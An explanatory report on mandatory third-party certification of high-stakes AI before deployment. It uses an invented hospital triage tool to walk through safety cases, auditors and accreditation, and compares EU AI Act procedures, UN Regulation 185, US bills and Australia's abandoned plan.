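# Third-party certification of high-stakes AI before deployment: safety cases, accredited auditors and time-limited certificates

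## What certification before deployment is and who takes part

Third-party certification before deployment requires the maker of a product that can do serious harm to convince an independent body that the product is safe enough for a stated purpose before anyone uses it. The developer of a high-stakes AI system, one whose failure could kill people or do comparable damage, would make this case in writing. An accredited outside auditor would check the argument and test the system, and a certificate with an end date would then allow deployment.

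No jurisdiction yet applies that whole regime to AI in general. It is a theoretical model that combines parts of medical-device law, nuclear safety and other older fields, and existing laws and proposals only partly match it. Following one invented system through the regime is the easiest way to see how its parts fit together.

### From finished product to expired certificate

Suppose a company has built a tool that ranks patients in a hospital emergency department by urgency. When each patient arrives, a nurse enters their age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and a few lines of notes. The tool is simple compared with the big chatbots, but its mistakes can kill. For example, a patient with sepsis who is ranked ninth may collapse before a doctor sees them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI cover a system that prioritises emergency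 department patients, even if it makes no clinical assessment in the formal sense.

Under the model regime, once the engineers think the tool is finished, the company must still write a safety case before it can sell it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A narrow claim is easier to support than a broad one, so the company might argue only that the tool is safe for ranking adults in departments where a nurse can override it, and claim nothing about children or ambulance dispatch. Its evidence would include trial results, records of how the engineers built the tool, and a plan for what staff do when it stops working.

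The company then takes the case to an auditor for conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Most of the field uses the vocabulary of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose *Conformity assessment* (2020) notes that the procedure can also show that requirements are not met.

The auditor checks the argument for gaps and tests the tool. Some of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. The testers might type the pulse into the blood pressure box, leave the notes blank, or play a patient who has learned that the words "chest pain" move people up the queue. The auditor also does bias testing, which measures whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups. A tool could have a good average score and still rank critically ill women too low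 twice as often as critically ill men.

Tests alone are not enough to decide whether to certify an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, explains that nobody can test software exhaustively. For this reason, European auditors of medical software have long wanted to see how the manufacturer develops its product and monitors it after sale, as well as the product itself.

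If the evidence is sound, the auditor issues a certificate, a formal statement that a named system meets the requirements for a specified use and period. Hospitals can then buy the tool. The auditor carries out lighter checks while the certificate is in force, and if the tool changes enough, the company needs a new assessment early. Unless the company renews the certificate, it expires at the end of the period, say two years after issue, and the company loses the right to supply the tool. An end date makes sense because the tool, its users and its patients all change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, for the most capable general-purpose systems, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

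### Who decides what

Four parties take part, and each of them can stop something.

| Party | What it decides | What it may refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Which use and setting to claim as safe, what evidence to offer, when to apply | To release a system it doubts, or to supply it for uses outside the claim |
| Auditor | Whether the evidence supports the claim and the system meets the requirements | To issue or renew a certificate, or to leave one in force |
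| Accreditation body | Whether an auditor is competent and impartial for this kind of assessment | To accredit the auditor, or to let its accreditation continue |
| Regulator | Which systems need a certificate and how much risk is acceptable | To allow an uncertified or dangerous system on the market |

The accreditation body, the least familiar of these participants, assesses the auditor and never examines the triage tool itself. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor is competent and impartial for a given kind of assessment, so a firm with an excellent record of auditing lifts would need a separate finding before it assessed medical AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) gives the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada as examples of accreditation bodies.

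The regulator has to decide how safe is safe enough, which is the hardest question. An auditor can estimate how often the tool ranks a critically ill patient too low, but it has no special standing to decide what rate the public should accept. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group argues that technical standards committees have no such standing either, and that governments have to set the objectives. Nuclear regulation provides an example. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes applying such methods to AI, reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators set limits for AI risks too, with one in 100,000 as an illustrative figure for AI-enabled biological weapons, and that developers have to prove they stay below them. Proving this would be much harder than setting the limit, because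 nobody has decades of operating data for that kind of event.

An auditor's power to refuse a certificate is of little use if it can't check the developer's claims. Under the early-2024 text of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, as quoted by CEN-CENELEC, the auditor may have full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It may demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It may access the trained model itself only after other reasonable methods have failed. If the system falls short, the auditor must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

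American proposals agree much less about who can stop a release. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, compared three proposals from mid-2026 in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, private verifiers would report a dangerous system to federal and state attorneys general, who could then ask a court for an order. The AI company Anthropic wanted government to be able to block or deter a deployment that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. Its competitor OpenAI proposed an advisory role for government.

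### Self-assessment, customer assessment and third-party assessment

The parties could also divide the work differently, or skip the outside auditor. A developer that tests its own tool and declares it safe has made a self-assessment. Under ISO/IEC definitions, even an internal audit by an outside consultant counts as the developer's own work if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. Self-assessment costs little and is done by the people who know the system best, but those people also want to ship it.

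A hospital, as the customer, might do the checking. It could run the tool silently for a month alongside its triage nurses and compare the two rankings. This has an advantage over any check the developer can run, because it uses the hospital's own patients. But a single hospital sees few of the rare failures, probably cannot inspect the training data, and has interests that differ somewhat from its patients', such as shorter queues or a smaller night shift.

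Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the developer and has no interest in the system as a user. Under ISO/IEC's definition, only third-party assessment can lead to certification; a self-assessment results in a declaration. Government is harder to classify. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among the organisations that represent users, while *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts government in a category of its own.

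*U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, describes a scale on which riskier products need more independent assessment, so not every product needs a third party. Requiring more independence than the risk warrants raises costs and delays products, but buyers have no grounds for confidence if the assessment isn't independent enough. The triage tool belongs near the strict end of this scale, while the same hospital's software for booking follow-up appointments does not. Osborne Clarke note that the Commission's draft guidelines leave appointment tools out of the high-risk class.

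### Certificates, licences, voluntary audits and test reports

A certificate is an auditor's finding, usually made by a private body that the state supervises. It controls access to the market only where a law forbids sale without one. A licence, by contrast, is permission from the state, and an official decides whether to grant it and is accountable for that decision.

The terms "certification" and "licensing" overlap. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. Some bills combine the two. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, as a full licensing regime for advanced models, yet the bill would rely on independent organisations for verification. The SAFE AI Act, a draft in the House, would instead place government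 evaluators inside the companies.

In a voluntary audit the auditor may be just as skilled, but its findings have no legal effect. In December 2026 six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore keep its pledge and still release a model before its auditor had reached a conclusion. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes similar flexibility among its members, who bring in outside assessors "where appropriate", at times and depths that depend on the model and the risk.

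A published test report gives only measurements. If the triage company announced that its tool agreed with senior nurses 94 per cent of the time, a hospital would still want to know which nurses, which patients, and what happened in the other 6 per cent. Brundage and colleagues find that public information about the most capable AI systems rarely includes such details. Readers often cannot tell under what conditions an evaluation took place, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When issuing a certificate, by contrast, an auditor commits to a conclusion about whether the system meets stated requirements. The certificate is only as good as those requirements, and ISO/IEC caution that it carries no legal guarantee of its own.

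### Checking first or holding developers liable afterwards

The basic reason to check a system before release is that some harm is irreversible, such as the death of a patient in a waiting room, which no court can undo. The people at risk also cannot see the evidence that might have warned them, because the company holds the failed trials and the training data. Publishing everything would do little to solve this, since, as Brundage and colleagues argue, many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Somebody with access therefore has to examine the evidence on everyone else's behalf. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

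The main alternative is to let developers release at their own risk and to rely on lawsuits and penalties when something goes wrong. The best argument for this is that a court can examine what the triage tool actually did in one hospital, while an auditor has to predict how it will behave in two hundred. In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts. Other commenters objected to having to get permission before release. Engine, which speaks for startups, expected mandatory certification to protect large established companies from new competitors. The International Center for Law and Economics thought licensing could delay even the correction of errors in products already on sale. This last objection is serious for a triage tool with a known fault,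 so a certification regime needs a quick route for repairs.

But liability is also hard to apply to this tool. Emergency patients sometimes die even in well-run departments, so a single death caused by a bad ranking looks like bad luck, and the pattern shows up only when someone pools records from many hospitals. A bereaved family would have to suspect the software, obtain the ranking and prove that it contributed to the death. Even if families succeeded, a small developer may not have the money to pay for many deaths.

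Officials can face the same lack of information when they enforce rules. The California law SB 53 holds AI developers to their own published safety commitments. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that, without systematic verification, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

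The case for checking the triage tool before deployment looks stronger because the harm is fatal and hard to trace, and tests can catch at least part of it. That reasoning does not apply to all software, and NTIA calls mandatory certification of every AI system impractical. Legislators can also combine testing with liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would have models tested before release and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Legislators would also have to decide whether a certificate should protect its holder in court. Fathom's scheme offers companies "legal clarity" as a reward for taking part, which would weaken the deterrent effect of liability somewhat in order to get more systems checked.

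Existing law includes parts of this regime. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum essay, proposes combining a safety case with an independent audit and a regulator able to block release. Europe is where the triage tool would come closest to facing the full regime. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that emergency triage software may count as a medical device there, and that a device in all but the lowest risk class generally needs an outside assessor's approval.

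## Which AI systems the law requires to be certified

Few AI systems need an outside auditor's certificate by law, and the triage tool may or may not be one of them. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules, but under it developers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which governments adopted in June 2026, comes closer to the full regime. The strongest American schemes are still bills. Australia planned mandatory conformity assessment but dropped the plan.

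### How the EU AI Act decides who assesses a system

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists EU product laws. If one of these laws requires a third party to assess a product before sale, an AI system is high-risk if it is that product or a safety component of it.

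A developer can argue that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. It must show that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment without materially influencing the decision. It must also document this reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, can overrule the developer. The developer also faces fines if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. The triage company would be very unlikely to succeed with this argument, because its tool is meant to influence who sees a doctor first.

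Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the article's current wording. The developer must first check Section A of Annex I, which lists laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. If one of those laws covers the system, the developer follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. This applies even if the system's use is also listed in Annex III, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made explicit.

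That rule is the most important part of Article 43 for the triage tool. If the tool were only a listed use, the company would assess it alone. If it is also a medical device above the lowest risk class, it generally needs a notified body, an auditor that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under product law. Which route applies depends largely on what the company says the tool is for, so a company that wanted to avoid an auditor would have a reason to describe it as queue management rather than medicine. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a tool would probably still be high-risk, but its maker could assess it without outside help.

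Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and once they are officially listed, a manufacturer that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may skip the assessor only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Commission writes common specifications when standards are missing or inadequate. The 2026 amendments add that a manufacturer does not have to choose a third-party procedure just because its product contains AI.

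If no Section A law applies, the Act itself can require an outside auditor only for the biometric uses on the Annex III list, which are remote identification of people, sorting people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. A developer that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body. A developer must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied common specifications that were available. If the Commission listed a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

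Under this rule, the maker of a high-risk biometric system can follow a standard instead of going to an outside assessor. The standards that the Commission had requested for the AI Act were still pending when *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examined the procedures. Without standards or common specifications, every maker of such a system would have to use an outside assessor. Once good standards exist, most could do without one.

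Developers of everything else on the list assess their own systems, and Article 43 does not offer them a notified-body procedure as an alternative. These systems include software that screens job applicants or grades students, and would include the triage tool if medical-device law did not cover it. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of auditors is a legal reason to keep self-assessment.

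Vehicles and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, so the AI Act leaves their assessment to each sector's own law. Legislators are supposed to amend those laws later to reflect the AI requirements.

Article 46 also contains an exception for emergencies. A market surveillance authority may allow a particular system onto its national market while the assessment is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system and ask for permission afterwards. If permission is refused, they must stop using it immediately and discard its outputs. For AI in Section A products, only the exceptions in the relevant product law apply, so Article 46 would not cover a triage tool that is a medical device.

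### What a notified body does under Annex VII

Annex VII contains the Act's own procedure for outside assessment. It examines the company as well as the system, and it takes two applications.

1. The developer applies for approval of its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. It lists every AI system that those procedures cover, supplies the technical documentation for each, and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body.
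2. The notified body judges the quality management system against Article 17 of the Act and gives the developer a decision with reasons.
3. The developer applies again, this time for one particular AI system, and submits its technical documentation.
4. The notified body examines the documentation. Its powers over data, testing and model access are the same as in the early-2024 text.
5. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the developer and the system and states its conclusions and any conditions.
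6. The developer signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance, and attaches the CE mark, followed by the notified body's identification number.
7. The notified body returns for periodic audits of the quality management system and may test the certified systems again. The developer must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or a new assessment is necessary.

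The certificate lasts at most five years for AI in Annex I products and four for Annex III uses. It is harder to shop around for a lenient auditor because of the written declaration in the first step, and because notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they have refused or withdrawn.

This procedure closely resembles the model regime, but there is an important difference in what the company has to show. Its technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and robustness, whereas a safety case must argue that the system is safe enough for its use. A system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way that nobody anticipated. The Act allows for this in Article 82, under which a market surveillance authority that finds a fully compliant system to be a risk to health or safety must require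 the company to remove the risk.

### The gaps that borrowed procedures leave

Relying on older laws to cover so many products has side effects. To look for them, Jacobs and colleagues, all from Germany's national accreditation body, built a table matching each assessment procedure in the Section A laws with the products it can apply to. Most of these laws draw on a common EU set of modules, lettered A to H, and often let the manufacturer choose among several.

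The Act's definition of high risk is circular for AI safety components in regulated products, because such a component counts as high-risk only if the product already needed a third-party assessment. Most of the product laws were written without AI in mind, and adding AI can make a product more dangerous than regulators assumed. A product that never needed an outside assessment can therefore gain an AI safety component without entering the high-risk class. It is then exempt from all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, not only third-party assessment. According to the Act's own preamble, sector laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

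The clearest example is the custom-made medical device, which EU law exempts from third-party assessment, however risky it is, unless it is an implant in the highest risk class. Custom-made software whose advice could lead to a patient's death therefore avoids the high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues consider the case especially relevant because AI lends itself to personalised medicine, and they want legislators to correct it urgently. Their table shows which procedures the law permits but doesn't count devices on sale, so it is unclear how many products avoid the high-risk class this way.

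Their other main finding is that some of the borrowed procedures involve a notified body but no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. A manufacturer may, for example, combine module B, in which a notified body examines the product type, with module C, in which the manufacturer itself ensures that later units match the type. This division of labour is reasonable for a product that does not change after it is built, but an AI system that continues to learn may get worse after the examination, and an opaque one may behave in ways the examination did not reveal. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection of such a system is inconclusive unless the assessor also examines how the company handles changes and surprises.

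The Commission's first draft of the Digital Omnibus added the missing assessment of the quality management system, but deleted the clause that lets notified bodies demand data and run tests under the borrowed procedures. Under module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, a notified body could then have approved a product without testing its AI. Jacobs and colleagues completed their analysis before the final text existed. The final text requires both an assessment of the quality management system and an examination of the AI system, so legislators have met their objection on this point.

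The European Union kept the circular definition and narrowed the class slightly. AI used solely for purposes like convenience, service efficiency or non-safety quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act requirement, so that the requirement can be limited for those products. That could sensibly remove duplicate work, but it also gives each industry a reason to lobby for such limits.

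Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B, which also covers vehicles and aircraft. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### When the EU rules start, and what the Commission will assess

Under the amended Article 113, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. Article 43 was not postponed, but it cannot apply to any system until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect.

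The text does not specify which date applies to a triage tool that is both a listed use and a medical device. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies, because the tool is still a listed use even though it is also a device. The postponement does not change medical-device law, so a tool that counts as a device already needs the usual medical assessment.

The Act will apply to systems already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, one lawful sale before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The triage company could sell its tool to a single hospital shortly before the starting date and then supply the unchanged design to two hundred more without an assessment under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include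 a tool that public hospitals use. For other systems, the rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old designs.

The 2026 regulation also gives the Commission a role in assessing systems before sale. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, becomes responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which it can dismiss immediately if they perform badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly.

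This role is limited mainly to biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition service that a chatbot company builds on its own model. The group of systems built on a company's own model excludes AI in Annex I products, and developers assess most listed uses themselves.

### Automated driving under UN Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185 is the international instrument for driverless cars that most resembles the model regime. It requires a safety case for the automated driving system and requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system that an outside body has audited. A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards during design, production and use. It closely resembles the quality management system in Annex VII, but focuses on accidents rather than on product quality in general.

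The division of work follows the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind UN vehicle regulations. The manufacturer writes the safety case and runs the safety management system. A national type-approval authority then audits the management system, assesses the safety case and tests the driving system. A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, usually does much of this work. If the results are satisfactory, the authority grants type approval, which the manufacturer needs before it can sell vehicles under the regulation. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the work.

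Type approval is closer to a licence than to a private auditor's certificate, because a state authority makes the final decision. A drawback of mutual acceptance of approvals is that a country may have to admit cars that a less demanding authority approved.

The regulation binds only countries that have joined the 1958 Agreement and apply it. The United States is not a party. Car makers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and don't need the regulator's approval before sale.

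### American proposals for the most capable models

So far, laws have required certification for particular uses or products. This approach suits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) poorly, because one model can have thousands of uses. The EU AI Act does not require anyone to certify or approve such a model before release. If a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model may pose systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

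Three bills in the US Congress would regulate the models directly. They probably wouldn't cover the triage tool, which is a simple system by comparison. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December 2026.

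Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach, so the bill would change the legal basis for approval more than the practice. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also backed independent monitors inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks. He argued that only legislation could extend this to every company. The audit pledges that six companies made to the White House also fail to cover the whole industry.

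The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their fees. The bill would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a power that goes well beyond certifying finished systems. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. At the current pace of development, several generations of models would come out in that time.

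The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has changed the most. The version introduced in the House in July 2026 would have required independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the bill's requirements varied with the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks and incident reports. Its sponsors then wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. The revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

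Without a binding standard, an auditor would probably measure a developer against the developer's own framework, which may be strict or loose depending on how cautious the company is. Supporters of this approach see the flexibility as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules will fail because AI moves faster than any law can. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. His argument is a good one against writing detailed test procedures into a statute, but it is less convincing against setting a limit on acceptable risk, which need not change each time a new model comes out.

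States could act first. A California bill would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An on-site auditor can follow a model through training, when problems are easier to fix, but an auditor without the power to refuse a release is closer to an inspector than to a certifier.

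### Australia's abandoned plan

Australia came close to a general certification duty of the kind still only proposed in American bills, and for a wider range of systems. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The tenth would have required a conformity assessment to show and certify that a developer or user of AI had complied with the other nine. The proposal did not guarantee an outside auditor, because it left open whether the developer, a third party or a government body would do the assessment.

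The Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It relies instead on existing laws and sector regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise. An Australian triage tool may still need approval as a medical device, but no general AI law requires a further certificate.

The schemes differ most in whether anyone outside the company can stop a release:

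| Scheme | Who assesses | Approval before release | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: biometric systems | Notified body, or the developer if it fully applies standards or common specifications | Yes, where a notified body assesses | Law; high-risk rules start 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: other listed uses | Developer | No outside approval | Law; high-risk rules start 2 December 2027 |
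| EU AI Act: AI in Section A products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Yes, where a notified body assesses | Law; high-risk rules start 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Type-approval authority, with a technical service | Yes | Adopted June 2026; binds countries that apply it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations verify; a federal regulator decides | Yes | Senate bill |
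| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Testing first; government could block a model | House discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | No general approval; government could block a model | House bill |
| Australian guardrails | Developer, third party or government body | Never settled in law | Dropped December 2025 |

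## How a developer builds a safety case

Regulators relied on lists of requirements, of the kind now found in the EU AI Act, long before they asked for safety cases. Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents showed that such lists can have gaps.

### From fixed rules to an argued goal

Britain formally introduced the safety case in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators of dangerous industries had traditionally written design rules, such as a required thickness for a pressure vessel's wall, which an inspector would measure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform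 killed 167 people, and four years later Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations.

Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company must argue that it has met that goal. For a pressure vessel, the company must explain why the vessel will not burst, rather than follow a prescribed wall thickness. The regulator presumes that the plant is unsafe until convinced otherwise. British regulators also expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

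A rule for the triage tool might require tests on 10,000 patient records, and the company could comply by taking them all from one hospital during a mild summer. A regulator that set a goal would instead ask whether the tool overlooks dying patients, and the company would have to explain why the records it tested are enough to show this.

Rules still have advantages. Buhl and colleagues point out that officials can check them consistently, outsiders can read them, and companies can usually show compliance more cheaply. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a weak one will sometimes pass because its reviewer has to use judgement. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases where experts don't know which precautions work, where technology changes faster than rules can be written, and where the few companies affected are rich and know more than the regulator. Those conditions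 fit frontier AI quite well, but they fit a small maker of hospital software less well. A regulator might therefore reasonably give the triage company some fixed rules, such as how the tool must handle a missing pulse, and ask for a safety argument about the rest.

### The parts of the argument, and two ways to draw it

A safety case starts with the top claim that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting. This claim has to be about an outcome, so "we followed the standard" may be useful evidence for it but can't take its place.

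The developer then divides the top claim into sub-claims, and keeps dividing them until each is small enough to settle with evidence. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) add in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that the developer must justify the division, since the sub-claims can leave out a danger. Evidence includes trial results and engineering records, and an argument explains why it supports the claim. An assumption is something the developer accepts without proof, for instance that nurses copy the pulse correctly from the monitor. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

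The argument has to establish more for AI than for ordinary software, where engineers can usually trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Locherer and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" in AI systems, meaning that nobody has written down which output should follow from which input. No engineer can point to the line of code that makes the triage tool recognise sepsis, so the company has to infer from trials, training data and the tool's behaviour that it recognises sepsis reliably.

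Engineers often draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals" and appear in rectangles. A "strategy" in a parallelogram explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a "solution" in a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold the context, assumptions and justifications, and a diamond marks a goal the developer has not yet supported. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

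In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the developer must link each claim to its evidence with an argument for why the evidence is good enough. This argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for frontier AI attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Test scores may well support that claim, but without the argument, a reader can't tell why a system's failure on those particular tests rules out an attack that nobody has thought of.

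A safety case does not need a diagram. The driverless-taxi company Waymo writes its claims in ordinary language and arranges them in tables, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The company's top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it applies this goal to the whole taxi service, including dispatch and roadside assistance, because some dangers arise outside the driving software.

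### A small case for the triage tool

Suppose the triage company's top claim is that its tool is acceptably safe for ranking adults by urgency in emergency departments where a nurse can override it. The company divides this claim into four sub-claims and looks for the best objection to each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: the tool places no more than 2 in 1,000 critically ill adults outside the urgent group | A trial that compared the tool's rankings with what later happened to patients in six hospitals | All six hospitals are in large cities, and patients elsewhere may be older or arrive sicker |
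| Resistance to misuse: wrong, missing or exaggerated entries do not push a critically ill adult down the queue | A red-teaming report, and records showing that the tool rejects impossible values | Testers altered one patient's entries at a time, but ten patients who exaggerate could together displace an eleventh who doesn't |
| Equal treatment: dangerous errors are not materially more common for one sex, age group or ethnic group | Error rates for each group in the trial | Hospitals failed to record ethnicity for many patients |
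| Human fallback: nurses correct dangerous rankings, and the department can work without the tool | Simulated shifts with planted errors, and a drill with the tool switched off | Nurses in a simulation expect errors, but after a year of good rankings they may stop looking |

The accuracy claim contains a number because Locherer and colleagues ask for precise claims that turn a safety requirement into something measurable. "The tool is highly accurate" would be useless because no result could contradict it. The regulator would set the number.

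The company could respond to the objection about city hospitals by running another trial in rural departments or retraining the tool on their patients. It could also narrow the top claim to large urban hospitals, which is quick and honest but reduces sales. If it decides that the objection is wrong, it has to explain why.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for this purpose that includes each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity. The rationale matters most when a developer dismisses an objection, because it lets a reviewer check the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For example, the triage company could list and answer many objections such as "the tool will not work in a power cut" and appear thorough without addressing the problem of tired nurses.

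The case should also remain useful after hospitals buy the tool. Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. In their example, if a system that detects people misses someone in more than five successive frames, the engineers treat the relevant claim as violated and look for the cause. The triage company could count patients whom the tool ranked as non-urgent but whom staff had to resuscitate within the hour. If the count exceeded a limit fixed in advance, the company would have to reassess the accuracy claim, even if the tool's average score was still good.

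### How doubt in one sub-claim reaches the top

The triage company needs all four of its sub-claims to be true, so doubts about them add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each and the four are independent, the reviewer should be about 81 per cent confident that all of them are true (0.95⁴). If they are not independent, that figure could be anywhere between 80 and 95 per cent.

The reviewer then notices that the trial included no rural hospitals, and confidence in the accuracy claim falls to 70 per cent. Confidence that all four sub-claims are true falls to about 60 per cent if they are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 55 to 70 per cent. Better evidence on the other three sub-claims can't raise it above 70, so the company would waste its money on another round of red-teaming.

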